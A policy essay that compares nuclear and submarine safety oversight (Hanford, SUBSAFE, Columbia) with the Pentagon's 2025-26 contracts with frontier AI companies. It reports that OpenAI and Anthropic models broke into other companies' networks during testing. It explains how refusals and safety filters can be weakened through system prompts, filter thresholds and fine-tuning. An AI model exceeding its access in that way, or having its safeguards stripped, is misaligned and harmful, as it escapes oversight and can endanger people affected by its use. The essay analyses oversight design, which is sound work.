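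### Government plants, private managers

The Manhattan Project relied on government-owned, contractor-operated sites. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bombs, and the chemical company DuPont built and ran Hanford, the plutonium factory in Washington state. After the war a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), took over the sites and continued to have contractors run them. *Economy in Government Contracting*, from the 1960s, lists DuPont at the Savannah River plutonium plant, Carbide at Oak Ridge and the University of California at both weapons laboratories.

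DuPont was extremely reluctant to take on Hanford, according to the web page *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*. The job covered three reactors, a fuel factory and two chemical plants, all based on physics that nobody had tried on an industrial scale. The government agreed to cover DuPont's liabilities, according to a later Department of Energy review of wartime sites. A contractor with that protection has less to lose if its plant harms someone, so care has to come from its engineers' habits or the government's orders.

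### The extra tubes

Hanford's B Reactor was a 1,200-ton block of graphite with 2,004 aluminium tubes running through it. Water from the Columbia River flowed through the tubes to cool the uranium inside them. DuPont began construction in October 1943 and loaded the first fuel 11 months later, according to the Department of Energy (2020).

An earlier reactor design had only 1,500 tubes. In the Nuclear Museum's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*, Babcock, a DuPont chemist, recalls that he and his colleague George Graves warned the company's manufacturing director that this reactor would probably not reach its planned power. They asked for 2,004 tubes when the shielding blocks for the smaller design were about to ship. Some of the project's scientists complained that DuPont was too cautious, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

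A chain reaction continues only if each generation of neutrons is at least as large as the last, and the reactor had very few neutrons to spare. The physicist John Wheeler worried that splitting uranium might produce a substance that absorbed them. Physicists measure how readily an atom captures neutrons by its cross-section, in units called barns. Wheeler calculated that the reactor could tolerate a substance with a cross-section of up to about 150,000 barns. The highest value then known was about 50,000, so the margin seemed sufficient.

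The reactor shut down soon after it started. Wheeler traced the problem to xenon-135, whose neutron-absorption cross-section was about 3.5 million barns, 70 times the known maximum and over 20 times his limit. As the xenon decayed, the reactor restarted, produced more xenon and lost power again. The operators put uranium in the extra tubes, which supplied enough neutrons to overcome the xenon's absorption. They discharged the first irradiated fuel on Christmas Day 1944.

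The Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room* credits Graves with insisting on the extra tubes, which DuPont's technical director, Crawford Greenewalt, calls "the thing that saved us." A letter in Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up* credits another DuPont engineer, Hood Worthington, who added a third more tubes to the design because chemical engineers normally allowed that margin. According to the letter, the reactor reached steady power with about 1,950 tubes in use, so the margin was barely enough.

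The episode is good evidence for letting experienced industrial engineers build things. DuPont's engineers did not foresee the xenon, but they left a margin for error and had enough standing to insist on it over the objections of eminent physicists. The episode is weaker evidence about safety, because the extra tubes protected plutonium output, which the company and the Army both wanted. DuPont also asked for a practice evacuation, which would have protected only people. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, refused on the grounds that it would cause "a complete breakdown in the security of the project", according to ACHRE, the 1990s presidential committee on Cold War radiation experiments.

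### Secrecy and the Green Run

Between 1944 and 1947 Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air without telling the neighbours. In 1946 a Hanford biologist posed as a livestock specialist from the Department of Agriculture to hold a radiation detector to the throats of farmers' animals while security agents distracted the owners.

The Atomic Energy Commission reviewed Hanford's practices when it took over in 1947, and its advisers concluded that the risks accepted in wartime were not justified in peacetime. By 1949 daily iodine emissions had fallen by a factor of 1,000. All of this happened in secret, so internal oversight can work without public scrutiny if the people in charge want it to.

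On the night of 2 December 1949, Hanford deliberately released a large cloud of radioactive gas. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb that August, and the US Air Force wanted to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the gases they gave off. Hanford's normal emissions had become too low for this, so in the "Green Run" workers processed fuel that had cooled for 16 days instead of the usual 90 or more, and did not use the scrubbers that usually removed about 90 per cent of the iodine. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so 16-day fuel contains about 600 times as much of it as 90-day fuel. Without the scrubbers, about ten times as much of this iodine reached the air.

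*Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, gives the recorded release as about 7,800 curies of iodine, twice what the planners had predicted. A later recalculation raised the figure to 11,000. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 released about 15 curies, according to the National Park Service. Bad weather kept the gas near the ground and over populated areas. Staff later found iodine in animal thyroids at up to 80 times Hanford's limit.

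ACHRE judged the Green Run's effects on public health to be quite limited, and it accounted for only about 1 per cent of the iodine that Hanford released in the 1940s. No regulation limited such emissions at the time, and the participants thought the release safe. But the planners had no sound basis for their confidence, because scientists did not yet know in 1949 that people would take in most of the iodine by drinking milk from cows on contaminated pasture.

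It is still unclear who approved the release. General Electric had replaced DuPont as contractor, and its health division had day-to-day authority over when to process fuel. Jack Healy of that division told ACHRE that he had made the decision himself and remembered no pressure from the Air Force. GAO reports the recollections of two contractor officials. One said that contractor staff had judged the weather acceptable, and the other said that the AEC had not wanted to proceed but the Air Force had overridden it. Hanford's manager wrote in his next monthly report that the health division would resist another such release. Hanford had people with the authority and knowledge to refuse, but secrecy prevented outsiders from asking them why they had not.

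The public learned of the Green Run only after February 1986, when the Energy Department released 19,000 pages of Hanford documents at activists' request. The secrecy may have protected little of value. ACHRE found that a 1952 AEC report on detecting foreign nuclear plants mentioned the experiment only in a list of occasions when staff had used a certain instrument.

ACHRE accepted that national security can justify secrecy, but it distinguished keeping a risk secret from keeping its purpose and technical details secret. The government often gave notice of bomb tests while keeping the bombs' design secret. A warning before the Green Run might have let people stay indoors, though the committee would not say whether the government could have given one without compromising security.

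### An agency with two duties

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear energy to private industry. According to the NRC (the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which now licenses US power reactors), Congress told the AEC to continue its weapons work, encourage companies to build reactors, and protect the public from the dangers of those reactors. The last two duties conflicted because each rule the AEC tightened made reactors more expensive and slowed the growth of the industry it was supposed to promote. During the 1960s critics accused the AEC of weak standards on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and environmental damage.

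By 1974, supporters of nuclear power agreed with its critics that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies. On 11 October, President Gerald Ford signed the law that broke up the Atomic Energy Commission. According to Wellock and Boyle (2025), in *Atomic Fission*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a separate Energy Research and Development Administration began work on 19 January 1975. The energy research agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

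The split changed much less for military sites. The NRC took over licensing civilian reactors, but the research agency inherited the weapons plants, including Hanford, and continued to judge their safety itself.

### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, which runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, is part of both the Navy and the Department of Energy. It is responsible for the reactors from design to disposal, according to the department's *Powering the Navy*, and a small headquarters controls its facilities. Naval Reactors directly supervises the Bettis and Knolls laboratories, which work only for it.

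Ronald Reagan wrote these arrangements into an executive order in February 1982, when Admiral Hyman Rickover retired after building the programme and leading it for more than thirty years. The order, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, puts one person in charge of the offices in both departments and requires that person to have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion. According to the copy at the Reagan Library (1982), the director serves for eight years, and the secretaries of energy and of the Navy must both agree to end or extend that term. Congress later provided that the order remains in force until a new law changes it, according to OpenJurist's *50 U.S.C. § 2511*, so a later president cannot revoke it alone. Another statute, in OpenJurist's *50 USC 2406*, gives the director direct access to the secretary of energy.

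The Navy therefore cannot by itself dismiss a director who delays its ships. The protection is weaker against the White House, since the president can replace both secretaries. The eight-year term probably matters as much as the protection from dismissal, because a director who expects to serve that long will often still be in the post when an early shortcut causes trouble.

By 2003 the nuclear Navy had accumulated over 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the official inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle. If accidents happen randomly at a constant rate, this record rules out with 95 per cent confidence a rate above about one accident per 1,800 reactor-years. The record is impressive, but it cannot exclude a rare catastrophe.

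### USS Thresher and the submarine safety programme

On 10 April 1963 USS Thresher, the first of the Navy's newest class of submarine, sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. The Navy does not know the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress what it thinks happened. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to the pressure of the sea. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers tested as many as they could without delaying the ship, which came to 145. Fourteen per cent of those were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine.

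At least one pipe joint probably failed and let water into the engine room. Spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. Ice then seems to have blocked the pipes that carried compressed air to the ballast tanks, so the crew could not surface. Shutting down normally makes a reactor safe, but here it took away one of the crew's ways to reach the surface. Naval Reactors' care over the reactor did not prevent the failures in the submarine's pipes.

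The Navy set up a submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, within two months. It covers only keeping water out and getting back to the surface if water comes in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Within that boundary, the Navy certifies the design, materials, construction and testing of each submarine, relying on what it calls objective quality evidence, such as weld records and test forms that the workers have signed. If a record is missing, the Navy withholds certification, however good the work was. NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs the programme, traces some materials as far back as the quarry. Any later work inside the boundary requires new records and new signatures.

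Certification involves several offices, all of which answer for different things.

| Who | Job | Power over certification |
|---|---|---|
| Technical authority | Sets the requirements and judges requests to depart from them | Has the final word on requirements; can stop the process |
| Programme manager | Manages cost, schedule and performance | Presents the evidence and vouches for it; can stop the process, but cannot waive a requirement alone |
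| Safety and quality office | Audits shipyards, contractors and the Navy's own headquarters | Must agree; can stop the process |
| Certifying official | Heads new submarine construction, or undersea warfare for boats after a major overhaul | Signs, after hearing any dissent |

The Navy also assigns a supervising authority to each contractor to monitor its work. The last official to sign off on a new submarine is also responsible for delivering submarines, so he has his own reasons to want it finished, and the system depends on other people being able to stop him.

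Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, one every three years. Over the next 40 years, up to Sullivan's testimony, it lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, with 99 men. At the earlier rate it would have lost about 13. Scorpion did not have SUBSAFE certification, and Sullivan said that the evidence pointed to causes the programme would not have prevented. SUBSAFE cannot explain the whole decline, because submarines built in the 1920s differ from modern ones in almost every respect and some of the earlier losses would have fallen outside its scope. But luck is unlikely to explain so large a decline and the absence of any loss among certified boats.

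Sullivan, himself the programme's technical authority, openly acknowledged that it had declined in the 1980s. Audits and a senior review found that past success had encouraged complacency, and people had begun to treat standards as goals. The Navy had already set up the separate safety and quality office in 1985. In 2003, Sullivan also worried that staff cuts would leave his command with too few engineers to supervise its contractors.

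### What the Columbia board saw at NASA

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts, because a piece of foam had damaged a wing at launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to regard the strikes as a maintenance problem.

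The board compared NASA with Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE and the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research centre that checks launches for the US Air Force. In both Navy programmes, the people in charge of safety requirements are not responsible for cost and schedule. At NASA, the shuttle programme decided how much safety work to buy, so the safety staff depended on funding from the managers they were supposed to check. One official at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters at the same time, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

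Naval Reactors and NASA also handled internal debate differently. Naval Reactors requires contractors to submit their recommendations in formal, peer-reviewed written reports, whereas NASA often used PowerPoint instead. Naval Reactors' leaders insist on hearing minority opinions, and if nobody dissents, management has to supply the criticism. The Navy programme had taught more than 5,000 of its people the lessons of NASA's earlier Challenger disaster, while NASA had no comparable training based on its own accidents.

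NASA's relationship with its contractors bears most directly on public-private partnerships. From 1996 a single company, the United Space Alliance, took over much of the oversight of production and safety, while NASA monitored it through reviews and statistics, which it called "insight". NASA cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half and lost many experienced engineers. In November 1996 an advisory panel approved the new contract, finding no unacceptable risk. After 2001 the shuttle programme no longer required Boeing, which did the hazard analysis, to consider the shuttle as a whole. NASA gradually lost the ability to tell whether the contractor was right, because it had handed over the checking along with the work.

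An organisation other than a government office can do the checking, as the Aerospace Corporation did for the Air Force. The failure rate was 2.9 per cent for the Air Force launches it verified and 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. The board attributed the lower rate to the verification, but the two groups probably also differed in their rockets and in how much each customer would spend, so verification may explain only part of the gap.

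Official reviews had found in 1986, 1990 and 1999 that NASA's safety organisation lacked independence. NASA's *NNBE Progress Report 2* (2003) records that a joint team had begun studying SUBSAFE in August 2002, five months before Columbia's last flight, so ignorance was not NASA's main problem. The board's chairman, Harold Gehman, expected NASA to be careful straight after the accident. According to SpaceNews, he wanted a process that would still work 12 or 18 months later, when cost and schedule pressure had returned, without top managers having to step in.

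### How far the comparison with AI goes

Engineers can calculate how thick a pipe must be to withstand the pressure at a given depth, but AI developers cannot work out how a model will behave on an untried request, even though they can read every weight in it. The surprise of 1944 showed up as a falling power reading, and Wheeler explained it with physics he already knew. There may be no such warning when a model performs well in tests but badly in use. DuPont could create a safety margin by adding a third more tubes, because more uranium means more neutrons, but AI developers do not know what to increase to get a similar margin.

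The case for SUBSAFE-style certification is weaker for AI models than for submarines. A signed weld record is good evidence that a pipe will hold, because metallurgists know what a sound weld can bear. Records of how a company trained and tested a model are much poorer evidence of what the model will do, though they are good evidence that staff followed a procedure. In this respect, frontier AI is more like the space shuttle, which NASA treated as a finished vehicle while it was still experimental.

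The market is different too. The Navy is the only customer for its submarines, and a submarine that it refuses to certify does not go to sea. But if the Defense Department rejects an AI model, the company can still sell it to other customers. The civilian nuclear industry is a closer precedent in this respect, because the state had to control reactors it did not own. It did so by requiring a licence to operate a power reactor, and the United States has no equivalent requirement for AI models.

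The people at risk also differ. Sullivan told Congress that designers and senior managers, including those of the contractors, routinely go aboard for a submarine's sea trials. An AI company's staff do not share the danger when an army uses their model to choose targets. Civilians near those targets are in much the same position as the farmers around Hanford, who did not know about the risk and had no say in it.

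The speed of AI development is a smaller obstacle to certification than it seems. Certification needs a model that stays the same for a while, and AI companies release new models every few months and adjust them in between. Even a little further training can change a model's behavior in areas the developer did not mean to change, so a strict version of the Navy's rule on later work would reopen certification almost constantly. But the requirements can also be revised quickly. The Navy changed SUBSAFE's criteria 37 times in the first 11 years, or about every three and a half months. DuPont included its margin even while building a new kind of reactor in 11 months during a war.

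Copying is a much harder problem. After Thresher sank, the Navy, which knew where all its submarines were, immediately limited how deep they could dive. No such order would reach someone running a stolen or downloaded copy of a model's weights. Copying does help with safety testing, because testers can run thousands of trials on an exact duplicate of a model, which nobody can do with a submarine. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can also correct the model for every user at once.

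The lessons about organisation hold up better because the failures behind them had little to do with physics. A manager with a deadline will be tempted to accept a warning sign, whether a weak joint or an odd test result. The power to waive a safety requirement should therefore belong to someone who is not responsible for meeting the deadline and whose budget the manager cannot cut. That person needs staff who can judge the contractor's work independently. NASA gave up much of that ability in the 1990s, and the Defense Department's AI office, which has lost many of its technical people, would start from a weak position.

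AI certification should also copy SUBSAFE's narrow scope. The Navy certified only some aspects of a submarine's safety. A government could likewise start with one testable property of an AI system, such as whether an operator can always shut it off, and leave the rest to other rules. This would miss many dangers, but it would keep the government from certifying more than anyone knows.

Other features are harder to transfer to AI. The director's eight-year term suits reactors that run for decades. An AI official appointed for that long in late 2018 would have started four years before ChatGPT appeared, and the technical background that qualified him would have become outdated. A long term might still be worthwhile for the independence it gives, but only if the staff changes more often than the director.

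The AEC's history also suggests that separating promotion from regulation in the civilian market would leave military AI largely untouched, as it did the weapons plants. A defence ministry that wants AI quickly and also decides whether it is safe enough has the same conflict of interest the AEC had at Hanford, and secrecy makes the conflict harder to see. Under ACHRE's distinction, a ministry could keep an AI system's purpose secret but still be required to report its failures to someone outside the chain of command.

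## The Pentagon's contracts with frontier AI companies

Google was an early supplier to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and used image recognition to find people and vehicles in drone footage. Thousands of Google employees protested, and in 2018 the company withdrew and adopted strict AI principles, as Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026) recounts. Maven continued and grew into the command software that Palantir now supplies.

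OpenAI also banned military use of its models at first, but in 2023 the Pentagon was already using them through Microsoft, which had a licence to OpenAI's technology and sold it under a different policy, according to OpenAI employees cited by TechRadar. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban in January 2024. Google has since removed the language on weapons from its principles, The Next Web reports, and has made its Gemini model available to three million Pentagon personnel.

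### The prototype agreements of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's central AI office, the CDAO (2025), announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps, such as searching files and then drafting a plan, instead of answering one question at a time.

HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists OpenAI's agreement as a prototype "other transaction agreement", and Anthropic's and Google's have the same form. Congress allows the Pentagon to use such agreements to develop prototypes without following most procurement rules. If a prototype succeeds, its maker can often get a production contract without competing again. The Government Accountability Office examined 18 weapon systems that used these agreements and recommended that the Pentagon start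 tracking the production contracts that result from them. A small experiment can therefore become a permanent supply arrangement without Congress being told much about it.

HigherGov values Anthropic's agreement at $1,999,998, or 1 per cent of the ceiling, and gives almost identical figures for OpenAI and Google.

Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that the news site The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". All four agreements also go well beyond software sales by providing for a two-way exchange of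 information between the company and the department.

The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their future models, so that the department could avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. She noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing, and she called for independent assessment instead. The forecasts are still useful, because hardly anyone outside a company sees its unfinished models. But the department needs staff who can tell when a forecast is too optimistic. NASA largely lost that ability when it handed shuttle oversight to a contractor.

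xAI got an agreement despite a recent public failure of its chatbot, Grok. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that an update shortly before the announcement had caused Grok to produce racist and antisemitic comments and call itself "MechaHitler". The version for government customers may not have had the same fault, but the episode showed how abruptly an update can change a model's behaviour, and the department was soon asking for much faster updates.

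### "Any lawful use"

Defense secretary Pete Hegseth set out a new AI strategy in a memorandum on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". According to the blogger thezvi in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Anthropic's original contract had no such clause, and wording this explicit is unusual in defense contracts.

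Most of the memorandum is about speed. Hegseth wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a "primary procurement criterion". He listed testing, certification, contracting and hiring among the areas where "blockers" slow the department down. A new Barrier Removal Board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. One of his seven lead projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for tasks ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it).

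Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a model to pursue what its developers or users intend. If Hegseth meant it in this sense, he accepted that some military models would not reliably do so. But officials also use "alignment" for agreement between offices, and the memorandum does not define the word. In either sense, he preferred to field a system early and correct it later.

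There is a reasonable argument for adopting AI models rapidly. They improve so quickly that one chosen through a two-year procurement would be badly outdated on arrival, and soldiers find faults that laboratory testers miss. The argument works well for software that sorts supply records, but it is much weaker for software that helps choose targets, because people may die before anyone notices a fault. A letter published by Senator Warner's office (2026) accepts rapid adoption as a legitimate aim but criticises the strategy's "clear disregard" for legal oversight and testing.

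### Agreements for classified networks

The military uses classified networks for sensitive work, including mission planning and weapons targeting, according to The Jerusalem Post. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's Claude was one of the few frontier models available on those networks. When talks with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use broke down in February, the Pentagon turned to Anthropic's competitors.

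OpenAI announced its deal on 28 February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract itself allows "all lawful purposes". It bars using the AI to independently direct autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so this clause adds no restriction beyond those rules.

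OpenAI responds that the contract refers to the rules as they stand now, so its models would remain subject to them even if the government later relaxed them. The published extracts, however, specify a version only for the department's directive on autonomous weapons.

After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans to its Pentagon contract, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from commercial sellers. The NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's models. The added terms cover "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so they may not cover information that the military collects about Americans while watching someone else. The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract, so nobody outside could verify the company's claims.

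OpenAI relies at least as much on technical controls. Its models run only in the cloud, behind filters that OpenAI operates and updates, and OpenAI staff with security clearances work alongside the users. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a copy of the model on board, which the company does not supply under the contract. This is a good argument that ChatGPT will not steer a drone, but a model in the cloud could still choose targets in advance and send the list to a weapon.

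Google followed in April with apparently looser terms. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* relays a report in The Information, based on a person familiar with the deal, that the contract allows "any lawful government purpose". The contract describes the system as "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, says this wording has no legal weight because an unintended use would not breach the contract. Google also agreed to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks, and has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. A source separately confirmed the "all lawful use" term to Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026).

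On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle; the chipmaker Nvidia; the start-up Reflection; and Google, OpenAI and SpaceX (which had by then absorbed xAI). According to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the agreements allow "lawful operational use" on networks for secret data and for the most highly classified work. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies had contracts and others were still settling the details (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The department did not disclose what it was paying.

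Nvidia's agreement covers its Nemotron models. The Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* cites a person familiar with the agreement for its terms. The table compares the three suppliers whose limits are best known.

| | OpenAI | Google | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | Lawful operational use |
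| Limits | No deliberate surveillance of Americans; no independent direction of autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control | "Not intended for" mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Use consistent with civil liberties, constitutional rights and the law |
| Control of filters | OpenAI | Google, which must help change them on request | Probably the department, if it runs its own copy |
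| Basis of public knowledge | Extracts that OpenAI published | Press reports citing unnamed sources | Press report citing an unnamed source |

Nvidia and Reflection were included partly to supply open models, whose weights customers can run and alter themselves, although Reflection had not yet released one. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that openness improves security, and TechSpot notes that users can inspect such models. But once the department runs its own copy, the supplier cannot filter requests, see how people use the model or switch it off.

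Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that guardrails were "negotiable" with all the companies. According to TechSpot, the department maintains that mass surveillance and autonomous weapons would be illegal anyway. Senator Warren (2026) disputed this in a July letter to Hegseth, writing that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons and that it regularly buys commercial datasets containing Americans' personal information. She is right about the weapons, which the department regulates but does not ban. The disagreement over surveillance is harder to settle because "mass surveillance" has no agreed legal meaning, and the department could consider it lawful to analyze purchased location data even if Warren would not.

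Warren also asked for the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether their terms differ. Two days later, on 8 July, OpenAI restated its three red lines in a set of national security principles. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the company also says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. OpenAI's prototype agreement now runs until June 2027. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that Anthropic was still shut out of Pentagon work in late October, when it expanded its sales to the rest of the government.

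### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The Intercept obtained an updated OpenAI contract, version P00003, with a clause that seeks a model with "minimal refusal rates". Another document, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version with the same number. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny agreeing to the clause. OpenAI says that the department proposed it in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the final contract does not contain it.

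The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed contract, but a few hours later told The Intercept to disregard that confirmation while the department looked into it. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever agreed to the clause, but OpenAI's account confirms that the department asked for it.

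Developers train a model to refuse by showing it requests it should decline and rewarding it for declining similar ones. This tendency is part of the model's weights. Each conversation begins with system instructions, which users don't normally see and which might tell the model that it is helping bomb-disposal technicians. Separate filters, often smaller AI models, score requests and answers for danger and block any above a threshold.

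Engineers can reduce a model's refusals by rewriting its system instructions, which takes minutes and can be reversed just as quickly. They can also raise a filter's threshold or switch the filter off. Or they can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of answers to military questions it would otherwise decline. Fine-tuning creates a separate version with different weights, and training on even harmless examples can make that version less likely to refuse harmful requests.

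The department has good reasons to want fewer refusals. A bomb-disposal team, for example, needs to know how to wire a detonator, even though a public chatbot may be right not to explain it. Anthropic announced in June 2025 that its Claude Gov models, built for national security customers, refuse less often when they handle classified material.

A refusal rate is a poor target, though, because it counts justified and mistaken refusals alike. If soldiers send 1,000 requests and the model refuses 45 legitimate ones and 5 unlawful ones, its refusal rate is 5 per cent. Fixing only the mistaken refusals would lower the rate to 0.5 per cent, but removing every refusal would lower it to zero, so a model that helps with unlawful requests would score better. The blacked-out text around the clause may contain a qualification that avoids this problem.

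The clause could also be compatible with OpenAI's promise not to supply a model with its "guardrails off", since the model might rarely refuse while OpenAI's filters still blocked dangerous requests. However, a soldier would see little difference between a refusal by the model and a block by the filters, and might complain about the filters too.

### Why tests of the public version may not carry over

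A safety test measures a particular combination of weights, instructions and filters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a public model refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests and its filter catches 90 per cent of the rest. Then 1 harmful request in 100 gets an answer. Without the filter, 10 in 100 would, and if fine-tuning also reduced the model's own refusals to 50 per cent, 50 in 100 would. The published test result would still be 1 in 100, which is correct for the public version.

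Tests of a public model's capabilities apply to its military version better than tests of its behavior do. A model's knowledge and coding ability come mostly from its original training, so the military version will usually have at least as much of both as the public one. It may appear more capable if it refuses fewer tasks, since a refusal doesn't show how well the model could have done the task. How readily a model helps with harmful requests, or stays within its instructions, can change much more with fine-tuning or new instructions.

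Military users also write in their own jargon, attach classified documents that no public test includes, and may connect the model to tools that act on its output. Testers with the right clearances would have to repeat the tests on the military version in conditions like these. Hegseth's 30-day target leaves them little time, and they would have to start again with each new model.

### The military's own checks

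The department's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It requires rigorous testing under realistic conditions and designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need.

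The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, similarly said that the phrase "appropriate human oversight" in Google's contract does not necessarily require a person to be involved between identifying a target and firing.

The directive also applies only to weapon systems. A language model that ranks possible targets for an officer to approve is probably not a weapon system, so it may never go through the review. Yet an officer with two minutes for each of several hundred suggestions may accept them with little scrutiny. Warren asked Hegseth whether the department uses AI to select targets and how it checks that the results are accurate.

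The department can rewrite the directive without Congress. In his January memorandum, Hegseth told the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy. The Barrier Removal Board, which can waive non-statutory requirements, might in principle be able to waive the directive too. OpenAI's reference to the directive by date would offer some protection against such changes, but only for OpenAI's models.

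Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that people who were not buying a weapon would judge whether it worked in realistic conditions. The Columbia accident investigators praised the Navy for this separation of duties and found it missing at NASA. In May 2025, two months before the department announced the frontier AI agreements, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from more than 90 people to fewer than 50. He argued that much of its work was redundant and not required by law. Some of the staff may have been redundant, but the department was about to adopt a technology that few of its testers had experience with.

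With fewer testers of its own, the department has to rely more on the companies. The Brennan Center for Justice warns that industry leaders are gaining influence over the testing and oversight of products in which they have a financial stake. In an interview with DefenseScoop, Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's former Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, criticised how little a defence official would say about testing the four companies' models. He thought the official should have said that the department was working, or would work, with each company to understand its tests. Shanahan said that when he ran the centre, he had talked openly about testing while keeping sensitive details secret.

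Military lawyers review each new weapon to check that its intended use would comply with the law of war. This review suits a missile, which has one purpose and rarely changes. It is less suited to a general-purpose model, which has thousands of uses, because approval of one version for one task is little evidence that the next version, or use for another task, would comply. Lawyers also advise commanders on individual strikes. That check can still work when the software is updated often, if the lawyers have enough time and can find out why the software suggested a target.

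### Who should set the limits

The department's case rests partly on democratic authority, since elected leaders make the law and commanders answer to them, while a company's executives answer to neither voters nor the chain of command. The department accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions, which Anthropic denies. OpenAI accepts part of the argument, writing in its July principles that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone".

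The argument is strong where the law is clear, but the law on military AI has large gaps, and Axios reported in April that Congress had stalled on filling them. Where there is no law, "any lawful use" leaves the decision to the department, whose leaders are also mostly unelected.

The department also argues that relying on one supplier is dangerous. Michael called it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and Cameron Stanley, the head of the AI office, has made the same point. Commanders would have a serious problem if a supplier withdrew its model or had an outage in the middle of an operation. This is a sound reason to have several suppliers, but it doesn't justify demanding that each drop its limits, since the department could switch to another model whenever one refused a task.

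Having many suppliers also weakens the remaining limits. If OpenAI's filters block a use, the department can try Google's model or an open model it runs itself, so in practice only the least restrictive supplier's limits apply. Warren cited press reports that officials hoped the May deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

On 27 April 2026, the day Google signed its classified military AI contract, more than 600 employees sent its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter opposing the deal. The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to The Peninsula's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). They mainly argued that Google could not know how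 the military used its models on classified networks, so it could be sure of avoiding harmful uses only by refusing all classified work.

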